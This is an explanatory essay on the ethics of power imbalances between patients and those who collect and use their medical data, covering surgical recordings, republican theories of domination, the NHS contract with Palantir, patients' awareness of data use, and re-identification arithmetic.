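# Power imbalances between patients and the users of medical data: ethical duties and moral responsibility

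## Who produces, collects and uses medical data?

Medical data are records of a person's health and treatment, such as doctors' notes, test results, scans, prescriptions and, increasingly, video and sensor readings from machines used in care. Hospitals collect them mainly to treat the patient. Researchers and companies also want them because they can use large collections of records to learn which treatments work and to train software. Most of the data come from patients' bodies, but patients rarely choose what a hospital records, how long it keeps the files or who studies them later. Ethicists treat this as a power imbalance and ask when it wrongs patients, what the holders of the data owe patients, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

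Much of the discussion relies on three roles that Zwitter (2014) defined in *Big Data ethics* for digital data in general. A data generator is a person or device whose body, actions or functioning gives rise to the data; in medicine, this is mainly the patient. A data collector, such as a hospital, decides which data to record, store and pass on. A data utiliser, such as a research group or company, sets or changes the purpose of the data and draws knowledge or products from them.

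### One operation, from camera to product

Suppose a surgeon removes a patient's gallbladder with the help of a robot. A camera inside the abdomen films the operation, and the robot logs its own movements. The hospital stores the recording with the patient's record. Two years later, it passes the files, with names removed, to a company that builds software for rating surgical technique. Hospitals and companies already do each of these things.

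Staff usually have to switch on the camera's recorder. In *Barriers to the adoption of routine surgical video recording*, Lam, Simister and colleagues (2024) followed a pilot in which a UK hospital trust put a Johnson & Johnson recording platform into ten operating rooms. Staff had to start the device by hand, often forgot, and uploaded only 57 videos in 31 weeks. With wall-mounted cameras, staff no longer have that choice. Houston Methodist Hospital in Texas mounted four in each of 15 operating rooms, with software from Apella that recognises events such as a patient's arrival. According to Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Is Associated with Increased Case Volume*, the hospital worked out the rules with its legal department and two committees, one for the operating rooms and one of senior medical staff. Patients agree to the filming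 through the hospital's general consent form, and the rooms have signs about the cameras.

A surgical robot records measurements automatically, so no one has to decide on the day to collect them. The manufacturer's engineers decided what it can log long before the patient arrived. For the da Vinci Xi, a widely used model, *Validation of expected objective performance indicators in surgical data analysis* (Li, Kamabattula and colleagues, 2026) lists the position and orientation of the four arms, every use of the clutches for the camera and the hand controls, and every burst of energy that seals tissue.

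After the operation, the hospital decides what to keep. In the gallbladder example, it files the video with the patient's record. Houston Methodist keeps neither video nor sound in the permanent medical record, and deletes video after at most 30 days and sound after seven. Only three officials may watch footage recorded between the first incision and the closing of the skin, and the hospital tells the surgeon whenever one of them does. The two committees must approve any new use of the recordings.

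Opinions differ widely on who owns such a recording. *Ethical perspectives on surgical video recording for patients, surgeons and society* (Walsh, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 publications, eleven of which discussed ownership. Two assigned the recording to the patient. Four proposed putting it in the medical record, which would tend to make it the hospital's; three proposed keeping anonymised recordings out of the record; and one suggested that the surgeon might have a claim, because the filmed gestures reflect years of training. Lam and colleagues interviewed 13 people, including three patients. Twelve favoured hospital ownership, and the patients saw little use in owning a video. Yet *Computer vision in surgery* reports a study of 49 patients in which 88 per cent felt that any ownership was theirs. The two results are hard to compare because Lam and colleagues interviewed so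 few patients, and the 49 were judging a hypothetical system that would capture everything in the room. Whoever owns the recording, the hospital has the files, so companies approach the hospital.

Before passing the files on, the hospital de-identifies them by removing names and other details that point directly to the patient. In *Appendix300*, a recent German project, Kolbinger, Kirchner and colleagues (2026) published recordings of 330 keyhole operations, nearly all of them appendix removals, from five surgical centres. Software cut out the stretches shot outside the body, and the team censored identifying text on the image and checked the result. Each video still comes with the patient's sex, age, symptoms and blood values, notes on pregnancy, tumours and earlier abdominal surgery, and the pathologist's findings on the appendix. The hospitals informed patients, or the guardians of children,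 that they would publish anonymised data. Local law did not require written consent, and the ethics committees waived it. The licence lets anyone reuse the files, so a stranger can become a data utiliser with a purpose that the hospitals never considered.

The anonymity of such files is a matter of degree, as Zwitter points out, because data with no trace of age, sex or place would have little content. Some projects keep a key that links each file to the clinical record, which makes the data pseudonymised rather than anonymous. Even without a key, someone may be able to identify the patient by linking the file to other data, which is called re-identification. The patients and surgeons whom Lam and colleagues interviewed regarded film from inside the abdomen as anonymous. The lawyer and the industry representative were less sure, because the hospital's location and the date and time of the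 operation might be enough to identify the patient.

The hospital made the recording while treating a patient, but the company wants to use it to measure surgeons. This is secondary use, which means any use of health data other than the care of the patient they came from, including research, teaching, hospital planning and product development. The regulation on the European Health Data Space, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), sets common rules for access to electronic health data for both primary use (the patient's care) and secondary use.

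At this point the company decides what to use the files for, within the terms the hospital has obtained. Those terms can impose few limits. *Can I have your data?* explains that United States federal rules do not require a data use agreement for de-identified health data, although a hospital may insist on one. In the European Union such an agreement is advisable and sometimes compulsory.

The study by Li and colleagues illustrates what a company can do with data from operations. They work in product development at Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot, and they analysed de-identified data from 1,016 operations, 244 of them gallbladder removals. They wanted better "objective performance indicators", numbers such as the distance the instruments travel during one step of an operation. Human annotators mark where each step begins and ends, but their marks vary by about two seconds,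 and the indicators vary with them. The usual method relies on a single pair of marks, while the company's method averages over the likely ones. When the team shifted the marks at random, the new method gave biased values for 49 per cent of the steps compared, against 57 per cent for the usual method. Surgeons and patients had both consented before the data were collected. The company needed data from all the patients' operations, but it used them to learn how to measure surgeons and learned nothing in particular about any of the patients.

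### The data controller

NHS England's *Identifying controllers and processors in health and care* defines a data controller as an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. ICO's *A guide to controllers and processors*, from the British data protection regulator, applies a practical test based on who determines the purposes and means of processing. For health research, guidance from the UK's Medical Research Council, MRC (2021), names the study's sponsor as a controller. It adds that organisations holding identifiable health information also owe a duty of confidence, separate from data protection law.

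In the filmed operation, the hospital is the controller of the patient's record. A company that only stored the video on the hospital's instructions would be a processor. If the company uses the files for its own purposes while they still count as personal data, it becomes a controller too.

Controllers and data utilisers are therefore similar categories, but the legal category of controller is narrower because only personal data have a controller. Properly anonymised data typically fall outside European data protection law, as Walsh and colleagues note, so a company that receives only anonymised data has no controller's duties towards the patient. It is still a data utiliser, and it builds its product from data about the patient's operation. Whether it owes the patient anything is then a moral question.

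### Where the roles overlap

In the operating room, staff and equipment generate data as well as the patient. *Surgical Data Science* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018), the founding consensus paper of the field that studies such recordings, lists images, vital signs and the motion of surgeons, nurses and robots among the field's material, and mentions sensors on caregivers and inside instruments. Under the recitals of the European Union's health data regulation, electronic health data similarly include what patients and health professionals supply and what machines record automatically. A video of gallbladder surgery thus shows the patient's anatomy and the surgeon's skill in the same frames, and software that rates technique evaluates the surgeon rather than the patient. In *Opportunities and obstacles in harnessing intraoperative data*, Hernandez and Marwaha (2026) see this mixture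 of contributors as one reason the governance of robotic data is still unsettled.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* describes surgeons as often being both "data generators and custodians", with a duty to keep operative data safe and to reuse it properly.

Hospitals also use the data they collect. Houston Methodist used its cameras to run its operating rooms more efficiently, and Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the system and the accompanying workflow changes added about 25 operations a month, or 7 per cent. This was secondary use within the hospital, with no transfer of ownership and no outside researchers. In Ankara, a hospital team uploaded anonymised surgical videos to Google's AI platform to test whether it could judge the blood supply of transplanted tissue. The team's report, *The Gemini Eye in Microsurgery*, states that the ethics board waived individual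 consent, and lists the hospital's lack of a data processing agreement with Google as a limitation.

Companies also collect medical data. The protocol of a British trial of hip replacement, *HIP Surgical Techniques to Enhance Rehabilitation (HIPSTER)*, states that the robot's manufacturer, Stryker, holds patients' CT scans to plan the surgery and could link them to the robot's session files. The hospital already shares data this way in routine care, under contracts that protect confidentiality. Another company, Apella, trained its software on data from 137,517 operations in 315 operating rooms, far more than one hospital could assemble.

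Surgeons might prefer that healthcare providers and patients have first claim to surgical video. *SAGES consensus recommendations on surgical video data use, structure, and exploration*, from an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons, ranks both groups above researchers and industry. In practice, companies often keep privileged access to large stores of real-world data while academic teams struggle to obtain any, according to a published reply by Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues (2026) to two fellow researchers.

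The three roles describe what a party does with particular data at a particular moment, and one organisation can hold two of them at once. In these examples, surgeons, hospitals and manufacturers all have more than one role, while the patient on the operating table does little besides generate data.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

The typical data generators in Zwitter's essay are online consumers and people with mobile phones, who produce data "voluntarily, involuntarily, knowingly, or unknowingly". The essay was not written with operating rooms in mind. Generators also include machines, and physical phenomena that instruments measure in great detail. Collectors control which data are available for use, and utilisers "(re-)define" the purpose of the data. Zwitter relates these roles to power, understood as dependence between parties, and holds that people who do not know what data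 others collect about them, or what the data can be used for, are at an "ethical disadvantage".

The terms entered surgery through a workshop in Heidelberg in June 2016. About 75 people attended and wrote notes on the moral, ethical and social challenges of the new field of surgical data science. T. Neumuth, of the University of Leipzig, turned the notes into a section of the consensus paper by Maier-Hein and colleagues. The section follows Zwitter's wording closely, but the generators are now patients, clinicians and technology. A later paper, *Surgical Data Science* (2020), dealt mainly with infrastructure, data sharing and how slowly research becomes products.

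Neumuth argues that the parties that produce data are separate from those that derive knowledge from the data, and that producers, "especially patients", often do not know or understand what others collect and why, which puts them at an ethical disadvantage. In Neumuth's view, control over data brings responsibility, so the other parties must act to prevent that disadvantage, and their "moral liability" may grow as control passes to them.

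The first claim needs correcting because the roles overlap. A surgeon or a hospital can both produce data and learn from them. The claim holds up much better for patients, who seldom take part in the later work on their own recordings. The other two claims may well be right, but Neumuth fits all three into one short paragraph, and Zwitter's essay covers all of Big Data in six pages. Neither text explains why a patient's ignorance should be an ethical problem when patients have always relied on doctors who know more than they do. Zwitter says that the disadvantage concerns knowledge and free will but does not elaborate. The essay also lists the usual conditions for holding someone responsible, without working out what they imply for a hospital that stores a video or a company that buys it. Both texts assert the link between control and responsibility, but the arguments for it have to come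 from elsewhere.

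## Who has power over medical data, and when does that power wrong patients?

A hospital can know far more than its patients about what happens to their records without wronging any of them. An ethical complaint therefore needs a basis beyond unequal knowledge, and Zwitter looks for that basis in power. Zwitter's essay defines one party's power over another as the degree to which the other depends on it or, alternatively, the degree to which it can influence the other. Power is therefore a property of a relationship, so the same hospital may have a great deal of power over a patient with gallstones and very little over the company that makes its surgical robot.

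### Measuring power in a network

Zwitter also holds that parties gain power as they gain connections, and cites a measure of "centrality" that the sociologist Phillip Bonacich published in 1987. Each party gets a score that depends on the scores of its contacts:

c_i = Σ_j (a + b·c_j)

The sum runs over the contacts j of party i. Each contact adds a fixed amount, a, plus b times the contact's own score. When b is 0 and a is 1, the formula counts party i's contacts.

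Suppose one software company has links to three hospitals, each hospital has four patients of its own, and there are no other links. Set a at 1, and call the scores of a patient, the company and a hospital p, k and h:

- p = 1 + b·h
- k = 3(1 + b·h)
- h = (1 + b·k) + 4(1 + b·p)

Putting the first two lines into the third gives h = (5 + 7b) / (1 − 7b²), and the other two scores follow from h.

| b | Hospital | Company | Patient |
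|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 19.2 | 20.3 | 6.8 |

A positive b means that well-connected contacts are an asset. This suits influence and the flow of information, because a company that deals with a hospital can learn about everyone the hospital treats. At b = 0.2 the company nearly matches a hospital, although it has three contacts and the hospital has five. All of the company's contacts are hospitals, while most of a hospital's contacts are patients with a single link each. Once b passes 0.25, the company ranks first. (The formula stops giving usable scores at about 0.38, where the parties' scores raise one another without limit.)

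With a negative b, well-connected contacts are a drawback. This suits bargaining, because it is hard to get good terms from someone who has plenty of other partners. At b = −0.2, each hospital adds 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0 to the company's score and to its patients' scores. The hospital's score stays at 5 because none of its contacts has a strong position.

Zwitter's definition joins dependence and influence with "or alternatively", as if they were interchangeable, but in this example they give the company very different positions. A company that already has the files and is learning from them resembles the case with a positive b, while one that is still asking hospitals for access resembles the case with a negative b. Neither case fits a hospital that runs its appointments on the company's software and cannot easily stop using it, because each link in this network counts equally for both ends.

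The patients' scores are low partly because they have no links to one another. If the four patients at each hospital were also linked to one another, then at b = −0.2 each patient's score would rise from 0 to 2.1 and each hospital's would fall from 5 to 3.1. The company's score would also rise, from 0 to 1.2, because the hospitals it deals with would be weaker.

None of these numbers shows that anyone has wronged a patient. The company's score in the table is always three times a patient's because the company is linked to three hospitals and a patient to one. The formula leaves out what passes along a link, who may refuse it, and what either party may do with it afterwards, so a hospital that guards its files gets the same score as one that sells them to anybody who asks. A national cancer registry would also have a very central position, and few people would call that an injustice. Finding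 a wrong requires asking what the powerful party could do to the weaker one and who could stop it.

### Power that no one misuses

Political philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) have tried to say when power is objectionable in itself. For Philip Pettit, the tradition's best-known living defender, people are dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices and they do not control that power, even if it is never used. O'Shea's *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* applies this idea to medicine and borrows an example from Cicero, who thought the worst thing about slavery was that even a gentle master could become oppressive at will. A gentle master's slave avoids ill-treatment, but can act only with the master's permission and has every reason to be servile.

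O'Shea uses Frank Lovett's fuller definition, in which domination requires both dependence on a relationship and arbitrary power within it. Dependence deepens as leaving becomes less feasible, more burdensome or more dangerous. Illness does all three, since a sick person has more needs and less strength to look for help elsewhere. Interference includes force, threats, deception and manipulation. It can also include a failure to act, such as when a pharmacist refuses without good reason to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs.

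Republican theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Some ask only for reliable rules that everyone knows, so that people can tell what to expect. O'Shea's example is a hospital ward where a written policy on visitors replaces a manager's day-to-day decisions. Others reply that the people who write the rules may be accountable to no one, and that power remains arbitrary unless those subject to it share in controlling it.

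A hypothetical hospital stores identifiable films and notes on all its patients. Its managers could show them to an employer, or use them to silence a patient who complained, and no law or outside body would prevent it. The managers are decent people who have never done such things and never will. By the republican standard, the hospital still dominates its patients, because their privacy lasts only as long as the managers' goodwill. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, the patients have lost no freedom. Moving to another hospital would not help much, since the first would keep their old files.

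Patients cannot know that the probability of misuse is zero in this case, even if a sceptic could say that this probability is what matters. Managers retire, hospitals merge, and new owners inherit the files. Patients who are unsure may also withhold something their doctor needs to know, or decide not to complain about poor treatment. O'Shea counts such fear and servility as further harms of domination, and regards the insecurity as a loss of freedom even before fear or servility appears.

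The decent managers do not seem to have wronged their patients merely by having the files, which they need for treatment. But they owe their patients some check on the power that comes with the files. They could keep a log of who opens each record, let patients see it, and give an outside body the authority to investigate. If such checks are affordable and the managers refuse them, the patients have a real grievance, even if nobody has misused a file. This verdict is narrower than "all uncontrolled power is wrong", but it fits O'Shea's conclusion that patients should not be *unnecessarily* at the mercy of others.

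The same test gives a mixed result for Houston Methodist, the Texas hospital with cameras on its operating-room walls. Its limits on viewing and storage largely satisfy republicans who ask for reliable rules. Those who ask for shared control would point out that these rules give surgeons some control over the hospital's power but give patients much less.

The charge of domination fits some uses of data better than others. Someone who holds an identifiable record can use it to embarrass, deceive or pressure a particular person. An anonymous video of a gallbladder gives a software company almost no power over the patient's choices, as long as nobody can re-identify the patient. Someone who objects to that use probably has a different complaint, such as that the company is exploiting patients by profiting from them unfairly.

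### Must patients be independent, and must they attend meetings?

Medicine involves a lot of dependence, and much of it is welcome. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman accuses republican theorists of misunderstanding this. Anyone who can help a frail person up the stairs can also push that person down them, so removing all such power would also remove much of the help. Alasdair MacIntyre goes further and treats acknowledging one's own dependence as a virtue. On this view, a patient who hands over a scan to a radiologist is trusting an expert in a healthy way.

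O'Shea replies that republicans object only to dependence combined with arbitrary power. Relying on a radiologist is no problem in itself, even when another would be very hard to find. When care cannot be separated from uncontrolled power, as is often the case between relatives, O'Shea treats freedom from domination as one important good to weigh against others, including health.

The reply is convincing for data, perhaps more so than for care at home. A radiologist must see a scan to read it, but the hospital can strictly control whether a company receives that scan two years later without making the radiologist's work any harder. Friedman's objection has more force where the two uses merge, for example when a hospital learns from past patients' scans in order to treat new patients. Strict controls could then prevent a patient from getting a better diagnosis.

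Stephen Latham worries, more practically, that non-domination "will take a lot of evenings". Patients would have to sit on panels, read policies and keep watch over institutions, which most of them would rather not do. Latham asks whether a competent government that voters can dismiss should simply provide the health and security people need. He concedes that citizens could divide the work, and that officials may behave better merely because they know citizens are willing to challenge them.

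Several of O'Shea's remedies don't require anyone to give up free time. For example, a government can make patients less dependent on a provider by offering them more choice of providers or more support if they leave one. Other remedies involve only the people most affected, such as forums where long-term patients can question the staff who have power over them. O'Shea also wants mental health tribunals, which review decisions to treat people against their will, to examine the power itself as well as each use of it. Patients can also set limits in advance with "crisis cards", which record what a patient who may have psychotic episodes has agreed with the care team about when staff will step in.

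That answers the complaint about time, but Latham also asks, more fundamentally, whether taking part has any value if experts would decide just as well. O'Shea says that people gain something by governing themselves and that hospitals run from the top miss much of what patients know, but does not fully defend the ideal. This question may not need settling for medical data, because a patient whose record is one of several million cannot usefully supervise the database in person. Someone has to do it on patients' behalf, and the practical question is whether that person gets accurate information and has any authority.

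### Data as a check on professionals

Doctors had power over patients long before databases existed, and patients sometimes need data to challenge it. In the early 1990s, parents who brought a baby to the Bristol Royal Infirmary for heart surgery had no good way to compare the unit with others. A public inquiry reported in 2001 that, between 1991 and 1995, some 30 to 35 more children under one had died there after open-heart surgery than expected in a typical English unit. No family could have discovered this from its own child's notes, because it required using data from many children for a purpose other than their care.

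Patients need to see their own medical records to dispute mistakes in them, such as a wrong diagnosis or a missing allergy. In the United States, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients who had access to their doctors' notes online. Of the nearly 23,000 who had read at least one note, about a fifth reported a mistake, and roughly two in five of those patients considered it serious. These are the patients' own judgements, and most of the people invited did not reply, so the true rate of error could be quite different.

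A hospital that stopped collecting data would therefore leave its patients still subject to domination and more reliant on what professionals chose to tell them. As long as somebody can hold the collectors and users to account, republicans have good reason to want large collections of medical data.

### The NHS Federated Data Platform

England's National Health Service has been arguing about this on a large scale for three years. In November 2023 NHS England, which runs the service nationally, chose a consortium led by Palantir, a US data-analytics company, to supply its Federated Data Platform. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the contract began in March 2024 and can last seven years, but NHS England committed to only three. It can then extend the contract by two years, and after that by one year at a time until March 2031. The contract is worth up to £330 million, according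 to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026).

*What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes the platform as a layer of software on top of the systems that hospitals already have. It does not copy every record into one central database. Staff scheduling an operation can see in one place what the patient needs and which operating theatres are free. NHS trusts, which run hospitals, and integrated care boards, which plan local services, each have their own version of the platform and are the data controllers for it. NHS England has a national version, and local bodies remove names and NHS numbers before sharing data with it.

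On paper, making each trust a controller spreads power widely. In June 2026, the minister Preet Kaur Gill stressed that ownership of the data does not pass to Palantir (McDonald, 2026, *Minister insists ownership of patient data not being transferred to Palantir*). Gill added that the NHS could not choose its suppliers by political preference.

But the trusts' freedom has limits. In January 2026 another minister, Zubir Ahmed, told Parliament in a written answer that the government had not formally mandated the platform (Parallel Parliament, *NHS England*, 2026). By April he was citing a planning framework under which every provider and care board is expected to join the platform and start using its main products by 2028/29 (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). According to a further answer in Parallel Parliament, 168 trusts and 24 groups of care boards had signed up by June. A trust that is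 legally the data controller may still find it awkward to refuse a system that the national body expects it to adopt.

Powell lists critics' other doubts, about the fairness of the procurement, the evidence of benefit, and whether the platform works with local systems. Many people also dislike Palantir's other activities and its founders' views, and fear that its presence will damage public trust. In June 2026 the House of Commons technology committee called the company's growing role across the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness". Good Law Project, which is campaigning against the contract, quotes this with approval in *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS* (2026).

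NHS England and Palantir answer that the consortium won a competitive procurement, that the contract has safeguards against lock-in, and that the platform is improving care. A government spokesperson quoted in Healthcare Management's *MPs urge Government to cancel Palantir's NHS contract* credited the platform with faster cancer diagnoses and thousands more patients treated each month. Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims*, reports that NHS figures suggest the company's hospital tool cut delays by as much as 28 per cent, but the figures do not show whether the software was the cause. NHS England published other improvements in waiting lists and numbers of procedures, but later added that it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect because it had not controlled for other variables. Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* reports that correction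 and the MPs' view that the platform "may have had some advantages" but had rivals.

#### Who could see the records

In mid-June, Gill apologised to the Commons health committee because NHS England had given wrong information to the National Data Guardian, the statutory office that advises the NHS on confidentiality. Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) reports Gill's explanation that the error was in documentation and had not affected the platform's access controls or safeguards.

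NHS England itself admitted in July, after a request from the National Data Guardian, that it had misdescribed Palantir's access in its data protection impact assessment, the document in which a controller sets out the risks of processing personal data. Palantir staff could view identifiable patient data in part of the platform. NHS England apologised "for any confusion this has caused" and promised to correct the document. Stan (2026), in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*, adds that the privacy watchdog could not verify that the access was necessary and warned that trust erodes quickly when such access comes as a surprise.

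Engineers who maintain a system may well need to see real records at times, and a mistake in a form does not harm a patient, so Gill's defence would be a good one if misuse were the only possible wrong. The republican objection is that people can control a power only if they know it exists. Outsiders relied on the assessment, among other documents, to judge who could do what, and it was wrong on exactly that point. While the error stood, neither patients nor the official guardian of their confidentiality knew who could do what with the data. This resembles the case of the decent managers, except that here an outside office asked questions and got an answer, so the check worked, though only after the platform had been running for about two years.

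#### The cost of leaving

Opponents of Palantir's NHS contract wanted NHS England to leave it at the end of its first three years, in March 2027. NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it did not want to continue. In June, Reuters reported that the government was carrying out a full review under growing political pressure (published by BNN Bloomberg as *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause*, 2026). By the autumn, two parliamentary committees had recommended against an extension.

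The review concluded that removing Palantir and changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). This closely matches O'Shea's account of dependence, since the NHS stayed at least partly because leaving had become disruptive and risky. It is weaker evidence that Palantir has made departure unusually hard, because replacing any system that so many hospitals use would probably take longer than four months. The government had also known the break date since the contract began and could have prepared earlier.

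On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would continue for two more years. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) gives the end date as March 2029. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said that the NHS must avoid "over-dependence" and being locked into a single technology, as Stan reports from POLITICO's coverage. The next contract will put more weight on open standards, which should make it easier to change supplier. The government wants more room for British technology, but foreign firms may bid, and Frith did not say whether Palantir could. Palantir welcomed the decision as "good news for patients and for the NHS" and said it would invest more in the UK.

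Campaigners disagreed about how much they had won. Good Law Project announced a victory. Hegarty (2026), writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, also saw possible progress, but pointed out that ministers could have ended the contract and instead chose to keep paying Palantir for two more years. The Doctors' Association UK called the decision a missed opportunity. In *Palantir* (2026), it backs a joint statement that asks for an exit plan now, before the NHS has picked a new supplier, and urges trusts to stop using the platform or expanding their use of it.

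The demand for an early exit plan looks sensible given the timetable. The formal search for a supplier will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. If it starts after September, it will finish after the current contract expires, and even a July start would leave only about two months for the handover. NHS England could use one of the remaining one-year extensions if the search ran late, but that would mean going back on the announced end date.

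Patients had very little direct influence on this decision. The NHS lets them opt out of some uses of their records, but that gives them no say in who runs the system. Latham might still regard this as democracy working well enough, because ministers whom voters can remove heard the objections, weighed them against the disruption and made a decision. Parliamentary committees and the National Data Guardian provided scrutiny, so patients did not have to give up their own time to do it. But the people acting for patients have had to work with an inaccurate account of who could see the data and with figures that cannot show whether the platform helps. Imperial College London is leading an independent review that may provide better evidence, but its final report is due in 2029, by which time the NHS should already have chosen the next supplier.

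## What do patients not know about the use of their data, and why does it matter?

Members of Parliament could question Palantir's access to NHS records because they knew Palantir ran the platform. Many patients know much less about what happens to their own data.

In the earlier example of the gallbladder operation, the hospital may never tell the patient that it has passed the camera and robot recordings to a software company. If it does tell her, she may be unable to judge what the company could learn from them or how easily someone could trace them back to her. Some later uses will not have occurred to anyone at the hospital or the company by the day of the operation. A notice would inform her of the transfer, but it would do little for her if she could not understand it, and it could not describe uses that nobody had thought of yet.

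### Uses that nobody mentions

Quebec lets researchers conduct observational studies on health records without informing the patients. The records are often, but not always, de-identified. In *Operationalizing transparency regarding the use of health data for research*, Cumyn, Ménard and colleagues (2026) report a telephone survey of 366 Quebec adults from late 2023. Interviewers first asked people whether they thought their health data were used for research. Of the 321 who answered, 172 (53.6 per cent) said no. Interviewers then asked those who said yes whether this happened without their knowledge. Only 88 people, or 27.8 per cent of those with complete answers, described the situation correctly.

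These figures are rough. The response rate was 9.4 per cent, and the participants were older and better educated than the province's population. Two-thirds had a college or university degree, against 45 per cent of the population. If education makes people better informed, awareness across the province may be even lower, but people who agree to a long phone call about health data could differ in other ways too. Some of those who said no may also have been right, because the interviewers asked about each person's own data, and researchers may never have used the data of someone with little in their medical record.

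In the United States, too, researchers can mostly use patients' records without their consent or knowledge unless the patients opt out, according to *Development of the authentication and authorization processes for the iAgree portal*, and patients often know little about opting out. Even those who agree to join a study often don't know which parts of their record the researchers take, when they take them, or whether another institution gets a copy.

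Most people seem to want to know when their data are used. Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, collected 199 completed surveys in the United States. Of the respondents, 181 (91 per cent) wanted to be notified if anyone used their medical information to build AI tools. Since 128 were comfortable with such use, at least 110 were comfortable with it and still wanted to be notified. For them, notification has value beyond the chance to refuse. The 91 per cent may not hold for patients in general, because the team recruited through an academic medical centre and a research database, over half the participants were under 35, and about three-quarters had at least a bachelor's degree. It is also easy to ask for notices in a survey, and people might feel differently after receiving many of them.

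### Information that patients cannot judge

American healthcare providers must give patients a notice of their privacy practices, but these notices typically use complex legal language that many patients find hard to understand, according to *Factors influencing patients’ willingness to share their digital health data*, an overview of earlier reviews. Many people don't read such texts anyway. Of 21 users of consumer health technology interviewed for *Self-monitoring of health*, 20 admitted that they had only skimmed the privacy information or not read it at all. One assumed that European standards protected users, but added that "nobody really knows".

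Even if the gallbladder patient read every word, to judge the risk she would have to estimate how unusual her mix of age, symptoms and blood values is, what other data a stranger could get, and what software might extract from the video. In the survey by Rinderknecht and colleagues, 76 per cent understood how AI can be used in health care, but judging such a risk requires much more knowledge. Her doctor may not be much help either. In a very small European survey, *Key Stakeholders' Knowledge, Opinions, and Interests on Real‐World Evidence*, 9 of 23 physicians did not feel very confident about explaining the research use of healthcare data to patients. Of the 27 patients, 17 had never had any education on the subject.

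### Uses and inferences that nobody foresaw

Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, reviewed 25 publications and held two workshops in the Netherlands, with 17 and 13 participants. They found warnings in the literature that new AI models can use old data in ways patients could not have anticipated, and that software can infer sensitive facts from data that do not look sensitive. More than half of the publications were commentaries, and the workshops included only two patients and two patient representatives. The study is therefore a good guide to specialists' concerns, but it cannot show how often these problems occur.

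Some inferences are easy for an expert to predict. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* that a patient's drugs and procedures often reveal the diagnosis. Other inferences emerge only when analysts use software to search for correlations that nobody had in mind, which Zwitter describes as typical of Big Data. Suppose that in ten years a company finds that the way tissue bleeds on old surgical videos predicts a clotting disorder. The hospital could not have told the gallbladder patient about this, and the company might then know something about her health that she does not. This is one reason why consent to unknown future uses is so difficult.

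Policies on the use of patients' data can also change after the data are collected. UK Biobank holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers. In February 2026, the government approved its researchers' access to data from the volunteers' general practitioners. In *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you*, the campaign group medConfidential complains that this broke a promise to use such data only for the pandemic.

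Even a hospital cannot know how long a file will stay anonymous, because data that look safe on release may become identifiable as other information accumulates. *AgentDoxx* (2026) takes this point from the legal scholar Paul Ohm. It also describes two recent studies that used language models to identify people in anonymised interviews published by Anthropic. One identified 6 of 24 interviewees and the other 9 of 33. These were scientists talking about their own research, which anyone can look up, so the results do not carry over directly to patients.

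### How a record without a name leads back to a patient

In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, identified the records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, among hospital records that had no names. The records gave each patient's sex, postal code and date of birth, which she matched to the voter rolls (Hayes, 2014).

A short calculation explains why this works. Take a file of one million patients with no names, only sex, date of birth and home district. Suppose there are 29,200 possible birth dates (80 years of 365 days), two sexes and 1,000 districts. That makes 58.4 million combinations. If patients spread evenly over them, each of the other 999,999 patients has one chance in 58.4 million of sharing a given patient's combination. The probability that none of them does is:

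(1 − 1/58,400,000)^999,999 ≈ e^(−1/58.4) ≈ 0.983

About 98 per cent of the patients in the file are therefore unique, and only about 17,000 share their details with another patient.

To identify the person behind a unique record, someone must know the patient's birth date, sex and district from another source and be sure of having found the right patient. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* therefore distinguishes records that are unique in a dataset from those that are unique in the whole population. By the same calculation, only 36 per cent of records would be unique in a country of 60 million people, so a match in the file could easily be a stranger with the same details. A colleague who already knows that the patient is in the file does not have this problem, so the relevant figure for them is the 98 per cent of records that are unique in the dataset.

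Less exact birth dates make a very large difference:

| Date of birth in the file | Combinations | Unique among one million patients | Unique among 60 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, month and year | 58.4 million | 98% | 36% |
| Month and year | 1.92 million | 59% | almost none |
| Year only | 160,000 | 0.2% | almost none |

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that people are spread evenly. Hayes made the same assumption for the United States, with 5,000 people of each sex in every postal area and 36,500 birth dates, and got 87 per cent, the same as Sweeney's famous estimate. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) used the 2000 census and found only 63 per cent. Golle could not explain the difference, but according to *How unique am I?* on AboutMyInfo, a website that Sweeney set up, the original estimate also assumed an even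 spread within age groups and postal codes, and was therefore a maximum. In reality people cluster, and a 19-year-old woman in College Station, a university town in Texas, shared her sex, age and postal code with 3,744 others.

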